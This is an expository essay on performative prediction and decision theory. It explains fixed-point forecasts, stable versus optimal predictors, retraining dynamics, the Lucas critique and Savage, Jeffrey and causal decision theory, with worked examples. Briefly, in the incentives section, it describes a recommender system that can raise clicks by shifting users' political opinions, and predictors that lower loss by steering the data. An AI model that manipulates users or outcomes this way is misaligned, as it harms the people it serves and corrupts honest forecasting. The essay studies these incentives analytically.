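# Theorems about agents that assume actions do not shape what is predicted, and what is left of them when they do

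## What does it mean for a theorem to assume that predictions leave the world alone?

Many theorems about rational agents, forecasters and learning systems take some part of the world as given, such as the probability of rain, the source of the data or the way an opponent plays. They then show what a good agent must do, believe or report. Such a theorem makes a no-influence assumption if it requires the given part to stay the same whatever the agent predicts, believes or does. This assumption is nearly harmless for weather forecasts, but it can fail badly when people read a forecast and act on it in ways that change the outcome.

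Suppose a traffic service announces each morning a probability p that the main road will jam that evening. Drivers who hear a high number take another road, and the true probability after the announcement is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Before the service existed, the road jammed on 80% of evenings, so the service starts by announcing 0.8. Enough drivers then stay away that the true probability falls to 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. Announcing 0.32 the next day is also wrong, because drivers come back and the probability rises to 0.608. The only announcement that matches the true probability is p = 0.5, the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

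The rule f is a reaction function, which gives the true probability of an event once the forecast p is out. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is correct after its own effect. *Consistent anticipatory route guidance* (Bottom, 2000) calls traffic guidance consistent when the forecasts behind it are still correct after drivers have reacted. It computes such guidance as a fixed point of a loop that runs from messages to drivers' routes, from routes to road conditions, and back to messages. Publishing a forecast can also do harm. *Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem* describes a congestion warning that sends too many drivers onto a small parallel road, making traffic worse overall than if nobody had issued a warning.

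The traffic forecast is self-negating, since a higher p makes a jam less likely. Self-fulfilling forecasts work the other way, and they can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank, where the readers are also the depositors. Their reaction function is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. A newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one of the three, though the bank certainly does. (Whether a fixed point exists at all, and whether repeated forecasting finds it, depends on the shape of f.)

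### Two meanings of "best"

A machine-learning model makes a different forecast for each case, so its influence can change a whole distribution of data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the field its name and its central device, the distribution map. The map takes a predictor with parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In the traffic example, it takes the forecast 0.8 to a distribution in which the road jams on 32% of evenings.

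A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would have a lower loss on the data it brings about. Squared loss is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a jam and 0 for none. Under this loss, 0.8 is not stable, because a forecast of 0.32 would have scored better on the evenings that 0.8 produces. The forecast 0.5 is stable. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is scored on the data it brings about. In the traffic example 0.5 is also optimal, but only because the fixed point happens to be exactly one half.

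In a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable predictor differs from the optimal one. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The predictor gives heads a probability of ½ + θX, and the coin's true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ measures how much the feature directly affects the true probability, and ε measures how much the forecast does. The stable predictor has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable predictor gives heads a probability of 0.75, which matches the true probability. The optimal predictor gives heads a probability of about 0.83, while the true probability is about 0.77.

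| Predictor | Forecast of heads | True probability it brings about | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best if forecasts had no effect | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

The forecast in the last row is off by almost seven percentage points but has the lowest loss, because exaggeration pushes the coin towards heads and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways of achieving a low loss: learning, which means fitting the data as they stand, and steering, which means making the data easier to predict. Switching from the stable to the optimal predictor raises the loss on the current data by about 0.007, but the resulting shift in the data lowers it by about 0.011.

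If the distribution map is constant, stable and optimal predictors coincide. If it is not, stability is easier to check than optimality, because it requires only data from the predictor's own deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking optimality requires comparing the predictor with every other candidate on the data that candidate would have brought about, and normally nobody has collected those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

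### Drawing the influence

Causal diagrams make it easier to see which influences a theorem permits. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Feedback therefore has to run through time, so tonight's jam can affect tomorrow's forecast, which is a separate node. For agents, researchers use causal influence diagrams, which add decision nodes for what the agent chooses and utility nodes for what it is trying to increase. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines a policy as the probability of each decision given each possible observation. In an example from *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system shows a user political or apolitical posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions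 together affect how much the user clicks. Clicks are the utility, so one way for the system to increase its utility is to change the user's opinions.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, which in the diagram means deleting the arrows into that node and leaving the others in place. This differs from observing the variable, and the difference matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose the traffic service knows about concerts and forecasts a high chance of a jam on concert nights, when the road does jam more often. Anyone who sorts past evenings by forecast will find more jams after high forecasts and may conclude that drivers ignore the service. The reaction function instead gives the probability of a jam if someone sets the forecast to p regardless of whether there is a concert, usually written P(jam | do(forecast = p)). Perdomo and colleagues likewise interpret D(θ) as the distribution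 that results from an intervention setting the model's parameters to θ.

Past records may not be enough to recover f. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if a fixed rule computes each forecast from the features of the case, the records do not in general determine the forecast's own effect, because cases with the same features always get the same forecast. Adding some randomness to the forecasts is one remedy.

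In the standard diagram of supervised learning, arrows run from the features to the forecast and to the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add the arrow it leaves out, from the forecast to the outcome. The tutorial *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* notes that, generally, the modelling assumptions of such a graph lie in its missing arrows, which makes them easy to overlook.

### Three routes of influence

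An agent can change the world by publishing a forecast, as the traffic service does. The people who act on the forecast need not be the people it is about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two hospital models as examples. One estimates the risk that a discharged patient will return soon. A high estimate prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the forecast tends to defeat itself. The other estimates the risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so the forecast tends to confirm itself. The second model is more likely to mislead an auditor, because the records will make it look accurate.

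Actions ordinarily affect what is predicted by changing later states, as when a robot moves a box. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, accounts for this effect. Its usual model, the Markov decision process, specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

The remaining route is through the agent's policy or beliefs, which can affect the world when others anticipate them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, so they behave the same either way, and careful driving seems better because it leads to fewer accidents. But if a manufacturer deploys many self-driving cars and everyone knows they are always careful, other drivers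 cut them off, making them slower and somewhat less safe. The harm comes from other drivers knowing the policy rather than from any single careful manoeuvre. Beliefs can have the same effect without being announced, for instance when a rival infers a bidder's confidence from past bids and bids accordingly.

Bell and colleagues reduce the structure to two actions. Let q be the probability that the agent's policy plays the first. The first action then pays 10q on average and the second pays 10q + 5, so the second is better by 5 under any given policy. But the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5q on average, which is highest when the agent always plays the first action. An agent that compares the actions while holding its policy fixed will wrongly conclude that it should play the second, even if its data are accurate. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about an agent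 whose choice someone has predicted. An environment that responds to the agent's policy as well as to the action taken is called policy-dependent.

### Where the premise hides

Nearly all theories of agents let actions have effects, and a theory of choice that didn't would be of little use. The problem comes from whatever the theorem assumes those actions don't affect.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, for example, values an act a by the sum, over all states s of the world, of u(a(s)) · P(s), where u is the utility of the outcome a(s) and P(s) is the probability of the state. The outcome depends on the act, but the formula has no way to make the probability depend on it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The states can't be lengths of life, because smoking changes how long people live. Savage's theory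 needs states that the choice doesn't affect, such as how the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoke. For the same reason, the states in the traffic case can't be "jam" and "no jam", and one would have to use the drivers' dispositions to react.

Some theorists repair the formula by giving each action its own probabilities. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) separates passive environments from reactive ones, in which the outcome can depend on the choice. In reactive environments, a rational decision maker uses one distribution per action. This handles the second route but not the third, because an action's distribution may still shift with the policy that selects the action. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume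 an environment where these distributions stay fixed whatever the policy.

Learning theory usually builds in the premise by assuming that data are drawn independently from a single source. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the standard formulation as assuming an "immutable data-generating process". This assumption covers both the sample that the learner sees and the population it will face later, and predictions can change either. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees without the premise. Its example is an app whose existing users react to its predictions, as future users may also do. In the paper's worst case, the sample shifts to match the predictions while the population shifts away from them.

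A version of this assumption also appears in games. Regret measures how much worse an agent did than the best alternative in some comparison class. After a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player can work out what "always paper" would have scored against the moves the opponent actually made. The comparison is fair if the opponent would have made those moves anyway, but an opponent who notices patterns would have responded to constant paper with scissors.

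### Why alignment researchers rely on such theorems

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than any that researchers can yet study. Theorems offer a way to infer what those systems will want, know or report. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) traces the field's concern with agents' incentives back at least to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent with low enough regret across many long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, and suggests that researchers might extract that model and use it to verify plans or predict human responses. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable and stochastic settings. Oesterheld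 and colleagues discuss oracle AI, a proposed system that makes forecasts and pursues no goals of its own, which designers might train by rewarding honest forecasts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives the motive common to this work, which is that safe interaction with AI systems requires some expectation of how they might act. These inferences are only as reliable as the theorems' premises, and the premise that an agent leaves its surroundings alone is especially doubtful for a capable system that millions of people consult.

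### A test for the assumption

A reader can find the premise in a given theorem by listing what the theorem holds fixed, then checking whether the agent could change any of it through its forecasts, actions or reputation. The formulas help with the list, since fixed quantities are often written without the agent's choice, like Savage's P(s), the probability of state s.

A proper scoring rule, for example, is one under which, for any true probability q, a forecaster's expected reward from reporting q is at least as high as from reporting any other probability p. This condition treats q as fixed, whichever p the forecaster reports. The traffic service's forecast changes q every morning, so the usual argument for honesty, though still valid where q is fixed, does not apply to it. We would need a new argument to show whether honesty still maximises the service's expected reward.

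How much a prediction changes the outcome can also vary. If the drivers' reaction had been f(p) = 0.8 − 0.01p, announcing 0.8 would have led to a true probability of 0.792, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al.) lets the data depend on the predictor, but it too assumes a fixed distribution map, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. Real drivers remember how earlier forecasts turned out. If roads keep jamming on only a third of the evenings with a forecast of 0.8, drivers will pay less attention to that number in March than they did in November, and f will have changed by then.

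## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome still come true?

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such a forecast cannot come true. In a book on economic forecasting written during a stay at Harvard, he dismissed the Harvard Economic Service's search for regular patterns in the economy. He thought the economy was too complex for that, but he also had an objection that does not depend on complexity, which was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*).

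Morgenstern compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Moriarty expects Holmes to take the train to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover safe again, and the reasoning never ends. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy, where far more than two people are guessing at each other's guesses.

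His reasoning shows that a forecaster who ignores the reaction will be wrong, but not that every forecast will be wrong. For example, the traffic service can announce 0.5 and be right.

### The replies of 1954

Two papers made this point in general form in 1954. In one, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their model of a market in which the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be. A published forecast P changes those expectations, so the price becomes R(P). R is a reaction function for a price instead of a probability, and a correct public forecast is one of its fixed points.

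Herbert Simon studied this question using election polls. In a bandwagon effect, a published lead attracts voters to the leader, and in an underdog effect it attracts them to the opponent. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and an underdog effect lowers the candidate's vote by 0.2 points for each point above 50% in a published poll. Publishing 55% then produces a vote of 54%, but publishing 54.2% produces a vote of about 54.2%. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, the accurate forecast is about 56.3%. A pollster who knew the size of the effect could therefore publish an accurate forecast.

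Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single number, the theorem can be drawn in a square with the forecast p along the bottom and the true probability f(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof by asking the reader to join any point on the left edge to any point on the right edge without touching the diagonal, which is impossible unless the pencil leaves the square or lifts off the paper. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem extends this to many numbers, such as a list of prices, provided the possible values form a closed, bounded set without dents or holes.

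The argument applies to reactions of any strength or direction. It requires the outcome to stay within bounds, as probabilities and vote shares always do, and to respond continuously, so that a small enough change in the forecast has only a small effect. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) later summed up the result by saying that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. The qualifier "most" is needed because Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, even with otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

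### When the outcome jumps

Suppose a city sends out traffic police whenever the forecast probability of a jam, p, is 0.5 or more. The police always prevent the jam, and without them the road always jams. The actual probability of a jam, f(p), is then 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The graph of f jumps across the diagonal f(p) = p without touching it, so no forecast comes true. Perdomo and colleagues use this function to show that a performatively stable predictor need not exist. A performatively optimal predictor does exist here. It forecasts 0.5 and has a squared loss of 0.25, while every other forecast has a higher loss.

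Jumps like this are common where an official acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff, so their actual chances of graduating jump at that point. But if thousands of drivers each have their own cutoff, the jumps are tiny and spread out, and the total response is close to a smooth curve. It is therefore fair to assume continuity for commuters, but not for a single hospital or ministry.

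### Finding the fixed point

A forecaster can prove that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is getting the private prediction right. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster must know every equation of the market and also how much suppliers will believe the forecast, since the correct forecast changes with their degree of belief. If only half the drivers believed the traffic service, for example, f(p) would be 0.8 − 0.3p and the correct announcement would be about 0.62 instead of 0.5.

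A forecaster who doesn't know f can still experiment. The simplest method is to announce a number, observe how often the event then happens, and announce that frequency next. The machine-learning version is retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data that the last model brought about, then deploying the new one. The table shows two runs, assuming each round lasts long enough to measure the frequency exactly.

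| Round | f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p | f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.435 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.539 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.505 | 0.930 |
| 9 | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Both functions have only one fixed point, 0.5, which is the correct forecast. In the first run, each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.6, so the forecasts settle there. The second run starts much closer to 0.5, but each round multiplies the distance by 1.2, so the swings grow until the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. For extreme forecasts, the second formula gives values below 0 or above 1, which count here as 0 and 1.

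The first function is a contraction, meaning it brings any two forecasts closer together by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly from any starting point converges to that point. There can't be two fixed points, because the function would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together. Brouwer's theorem requires much weaker assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is unique or provide a method for finding it.

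Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining is a contraction for models with any number of parameters, under a condition on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε measures the model's influence. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data distributions they bring about differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work (probability times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other.
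- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards, like the sides of a bowl.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single performatively stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

To see why, suppose two deployed models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd at any point. Each average loss has a curvature of at least γ, so changing its slope by that much moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. The lowest points are the two retrained models, so retraining brings the models closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. Under squared loss, the traffic service has β = γ = 2 and ε = 0.6, which gives the factor of 0.6 in the table.

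Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, even a minute influence can make the retrained model jump back and forth between the ends of its range forever. Even a stable model need not be true in Morgenstern's sense. If the available models are crude, many of its forecasts will still be inaccurate.

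### When the influence is strong

The failure in the right-hand column comes from the method, since a forecaster who moved only halfway towards each observed frequency would announce 0.6, 0.49 and 0.501, which approach 0.5. Palacio-Vera finds a similar pattern among drivers who try to avoid the route they expect others to take. They swing back and forth indefinitely if they correct last period's error in full, but the swings die out if they correct only part of it.

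Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if the reaction is linear, two rounds of retraining are enough to determine the strength of the feedback and the stable point, even when further retraining would diverge. In the right-hand column, the forecast first falls by 0.22 and then rises by 0.264. The ratio of the second change to the first is −1.2, which is the slope of f. The constant is therefore 0.38 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.1, and solving p = 1.1 − 1.2p gives a stable point of 0.5. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer identifies the feedback if the reaction itself changes between rounds, as it may well do when drivers remember past forecasts.

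For a single number and a continuous f, a forecaster can always find a forecast that comes true by announcing 0.5, seeing whether the event turns out more or less frequent than announced, discarding the half of the range that isn't needed, and repeating. No method this simple is available for models with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when εβ/γ is just above 1, finding a stable point is PPAD-complete, even though stable points still exist. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The result holds even for squared loss and linear reactions. Hardt's shortcut avoids this difficulty because each prediction there affects only its own outcome, while in the hard cases the parameters affect one another and must stay within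 fixed bounds. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs exponentially many retraining steps in the worst case.

Several recent results avoid this problem by letting the forecaster randomise, as game theorists usually advise Holmes to do. Farina and Perdomo call a random mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about. They prove that such mixtures can always be reached, without any condition on how people react. The proof uses no-regret learning algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model on the same data. This property is almost the same as the definition of a stable mixture, so it is enough to run any such algorithm and pick at random among the models it produced.

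In the police example, a forecaster who announces the average of all past outcomes, starting from a night without a jam, will announce 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half. A mixture of these late forecasts is very nearly stable. But the road jams every time the announcement is slightly below 0.5, and never when it is exactly 0.5, so residents who know the police's rule can tell from the announcement whether the road will jam, even though the forecast is close to one half. The forecasts are right only on average over nearby numbers, which is a much weaker guarantee than Grunberg and Modigliani's for continuous reactions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a related result for calibration, again without assuming continuity.

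A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore counts the deployments a method needs. For convex losses, its method finds a stable mixture of models with a number of deployments that grows roughly as d·log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/a. If the loss is strongly convex and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. This holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail.

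### Which fixed point?

When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast affects which one repeated forecasting reaches. The bank-run forecast has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Near 10% and 90%, the reaction function has a slope between 0 and 1, so repeated forecasts move towards those points. At 60% the slope is about 1.2, so forecasts near it move away. A newspaper that starts at 59% and keeps updating will end at 10%, where the bank probably survives, and one that starts at 61% will end at 90%, where it probably fails.

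Palacio-Vera describes a purer case, in which all depositors do whatever they expect the others to do. Any level of withdrawals can then sustain itself. An outsider can't predict privately where expectations will drift, but if everybody believes a public forecast, it will come true because it settles what they expect. If people only half believe it, it fails, so a forecast of 7/8 might produce withdrawals of 7/16. Credibility makes the forecast come true here, as knowledge of the market did in Grunberg and Modigliani's model.

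### A true forecast can be a poor one

In the biased-coin example, the optimal predictor scored better than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable predictor lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

The proof compares how much worse the optimal predictor fits the stable predictor's data with how much it can gain by changing the data. Suppose the two predictors are a distance d apart. On the stable predictor's data, the optimal predictor's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because the loss is strongly convex and the stable predictor minimizes it there. Changing the data can reduce the optimal predictor's loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimal predictor must do at least as well overall as the stable one, d can't exceed 2Lε/γ. For the coin, with forecasts restricted to numbers between 0 and 1, the bound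 is 0.2 and the actual gap is about 0.08.

The bound is reassuring only when ε is small. Suppose announcing p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.15 + 0.7p. Retraining converges to the only fixed point, 0.5, where the squared loss is 0.25. Announcing 0 makes the true probability 0.15 and the loss 0.15, and announcing 1 also gives a loss of 0.15. Every forecast other than 0.5 has a lower loss, so the one forecast that comes true is also the least accurate, and a forecaster scored only on accuracy has a reason to avoid it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen more generally by constructing problems with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β in which retraining converges to the stable point with the highest loss of all.

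Perdomo finds the same weakness in the standard that Morgenstern's critics used. A predictor can pass every statistical check that its forecasts match the outcomes they bring about and still explain none of the variation between cases. In 1954 the critics answered Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail, but they gave no reason to think that successful forecasts would be informative.

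### The Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem in their models of policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised estimating a model from past data and then using it to compare untried policies. The model's coefficients partly reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and people who expect a new one will behave differently. Perdomo considers the problem of forecasts that shape their outcomes central to this critique.

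Suppose past data show that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment, because the inflation surprised employers and workers. A government that treats this relation as fixed might raise inflation permanently from 2% to 6% and expect unemployment to fall by two points. Once people expect 6% and write it into wage contracts, the higher inflation no longer surprises them, so it no longer lowers unemployment. The government has judged its new policy on the data distribution produced by the old one. The economy is a policy-dependent environment because people respond to the policy as a standing rule, not just to this year's inflation.

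The usual remedy is to build models from things that policy supposedly does not change, such as preferences and technology, and to derive people's behaviour from those. This is like replacing "jam" and "no jam" with drivers' dispositions in Savage's theory, and it has the same weakness, because someone must judge correctly which things stay fixed. Many such models also assume rational expectations, that is, that people's forecasts match the model's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this turn in economic theory to Grunberg and Modigliani. Assuming rational expectations amounts to assuming that the economy is already at a fixed point, but the forecaster in the right-hand column of the table starts at 0.6 and never reaches the correct forecast of 0.5.

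## Must a coherent agent maximise expected utility when its acts change the odds?

Economists who rebuilt their models after Lucas usually assumed that people maximise expected utility, meaning that they weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Many alignment researchers expect the same of advanced AI because of coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent with any other pattern of preferences can lose things it values for no gain, and a capable agent would avoid such losses. Their mathematics comes from representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some assignment of utilities and probabilities reproduces them.

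### What each theorem takes as given

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (the same Morgenstern who thought public forecasts were doomed) published the best-known of these theorems in 1944. In their theorem the agent ranks lotteries, which give stated odds for each prize. Its preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
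- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

The resulting utilities measure strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

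An act that changes the odds poses no problem when the odds are stated, because it just gives the agent a different lottery. But few real choices come with stated odds. Savage's theorem derives probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, and Savage's axioms extend this idea so that preferences determine a single probability function. The theorem has two strong requirements. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. The probabilities of the states must also not depend on the act.

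Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction between acts and states in 1965. In his theory, "I take the umbrella" is a proposition like "it rains", and the agent can have beliefs and preferences about both. The desirability of an act A is the sum, over all states S, of Des(A and S) · P(S | A), where P(S | A) is the probability of S given A. Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in 1966. Its main axiom, averaging, requires that the disjunction of two incompatible propositions is neither better than both nor worse than both.

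| Theorem | What the agent ranks | What the theorem takes as given | What the preferences determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries | The odds in each lottery | Utilities, apart from the zero and the unit |
| Savage | All functions from states to outcomes | States whose probabilities do not depend on the act | The same, and a single probability function |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Propositions, including the agent's own acts | A stock of propositions that can be subdivided without end | Less: several probability functions may fit |

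### When a dominated act is the better one

Suppose a gang asks a shopkeeper for $10 and might do $400 of damage to the shop. The shopkeeper's losses are as follows.

| | Damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 410 | 10 |
| Refuse | 400 | 0 |

Refusing is $10 cheaper in both columns, so it dominates paying. If damage has the same probability d whatever the shopkeeper does, paying loses 10 + 400d dollars on average and refusing loses 400d. Refusing loses less whatever d is, so a Savage agent that uses these two states never pays.

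But suppose the gang damages 1% of the shops that pay and 95% of those that refuse. Paying then costs 10 + 0.01 × 400 = $14 on average, and refusing costs 0.95 × 400 = $380, so paying is better by $366 even though it is the dominated act.

The problem arises from Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, the principle requires the agent to ignore that outcome when comparing them. This is sensible if the event is equally likely under both acts, but if one act makes it more likely, how good the shared outcome is should matter to the agent.

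Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter, also titled *Decision Theory*, quotes the case of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails. It also works through an example of Jeffrey's about nuclear weapons. Both war and peace are better without such weapons, so disarming dominates arming. But for someone who thinks the chance of war is 0.1 after arming and 0.8 after disarming, arming has the higher expected utility (−10 against −30 with the utilities in the example). An opponent can reject those probabilities, but neither side can settle the matter by dominance, since they disagree about how the act affects the odds.

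### Repairs and their costs

Savage's remedy here, as for the smoker deciding whether to quit, is to choose states that the act doesn't affect. For the shopkeeper, these states describe what the gang would do in response to each act.

| What the gang would do | Probability | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the shop either way | 0.01 | 410 | 400 |
| Damage it only if the owner refuses | 0.94 | 10 | 400 |
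| Leave it alone either way | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |

Refusing no longer dominates, because paying is $390 cheaper in the middle row. The averages are $14 and $380, as they should be. This repair works whenever someone can list the right states, but the list grows fast. Ten acts with ten possible outcomes each require ten billion states. The repair is also circular, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's article considers the more serious problem. Savage wanted to derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but the modeller must already know which states the agent believes to be independent of its acts. The gang's disposition may also depend on the shopkeeper's policy. If gangs seek out shopkeepers with a reputation for paying, the probabilities in the table change with that policy, and the states must be redefined again.

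Jeffrey's formula needs no special states. The shopkeeper uses 0.01 as the probability of damage given payment and 0.95 as the probability given refusal. But in Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose an agent's preferences fit a probability of 0.4 for rain, with a desirability of 1.5, and 0.6 for dry weather, with a desirability of −1. The same preferences also fit probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, with desirabilities of about 0.86 and −2, so an observer who knew all of them still couldn't tell whether the agent thought rain more likely than dry weather. The second description comes from multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 plus half its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same factor. This leaves the ranking of propositions unchanged, provided that none has a desirability of −2 or below in the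 first description.

Some theorists restore uniqueness by adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable, and Richard Bradley does so by letting the agent rank conditional statements too. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* still favours Jeffrey's framework for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, because Savage's cannot represent the agent's beliefs about its own acts. The paper also distinguishes a framework, which describes beliefs and preferences, from a decision rule, which selects an act, so one can accept Jeffrey's framework without accepting his rule.

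That rule, evidential decision theory, is to choose the act with the highest desirability. An act's desirability depends on everything the act is evidence for, including things it can't affect. In one of Titelbaum's examples, a drinker knows that people with addictive personalities tend to order a third cocktail and also tend to become smokers. The drink adds 1 unit of utility and becoming a smoker subtracts 100. Suppose the probability of becoming a smoker is 0.3 given the drink and 0.2 without it. The drink then has a desirability of 1 − 30 = −29, against −20 for abstaining, so abstaining is the choice under the rule. Yet the drink doesn't affect the drinker's personality or whether they take up smoking.

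Causal decision theorists therefore replace P(S | A) with a causal probability, which measures how likely S would be if the agent did A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the aim as tracking an act's efficacy rather than its auspiciousness. The shopkeeper still pays, because refusing causes damage, and the drinker orders the cocktail. A common version of the rule, which goes back to David Lewis, uses unconditional probabilities for hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts. These hypotheses resemble the rows of the gang table, so causal decision theory allows for whatever the act causes and keeps Savage's premise for everything else, including a prediction that someone has already made.

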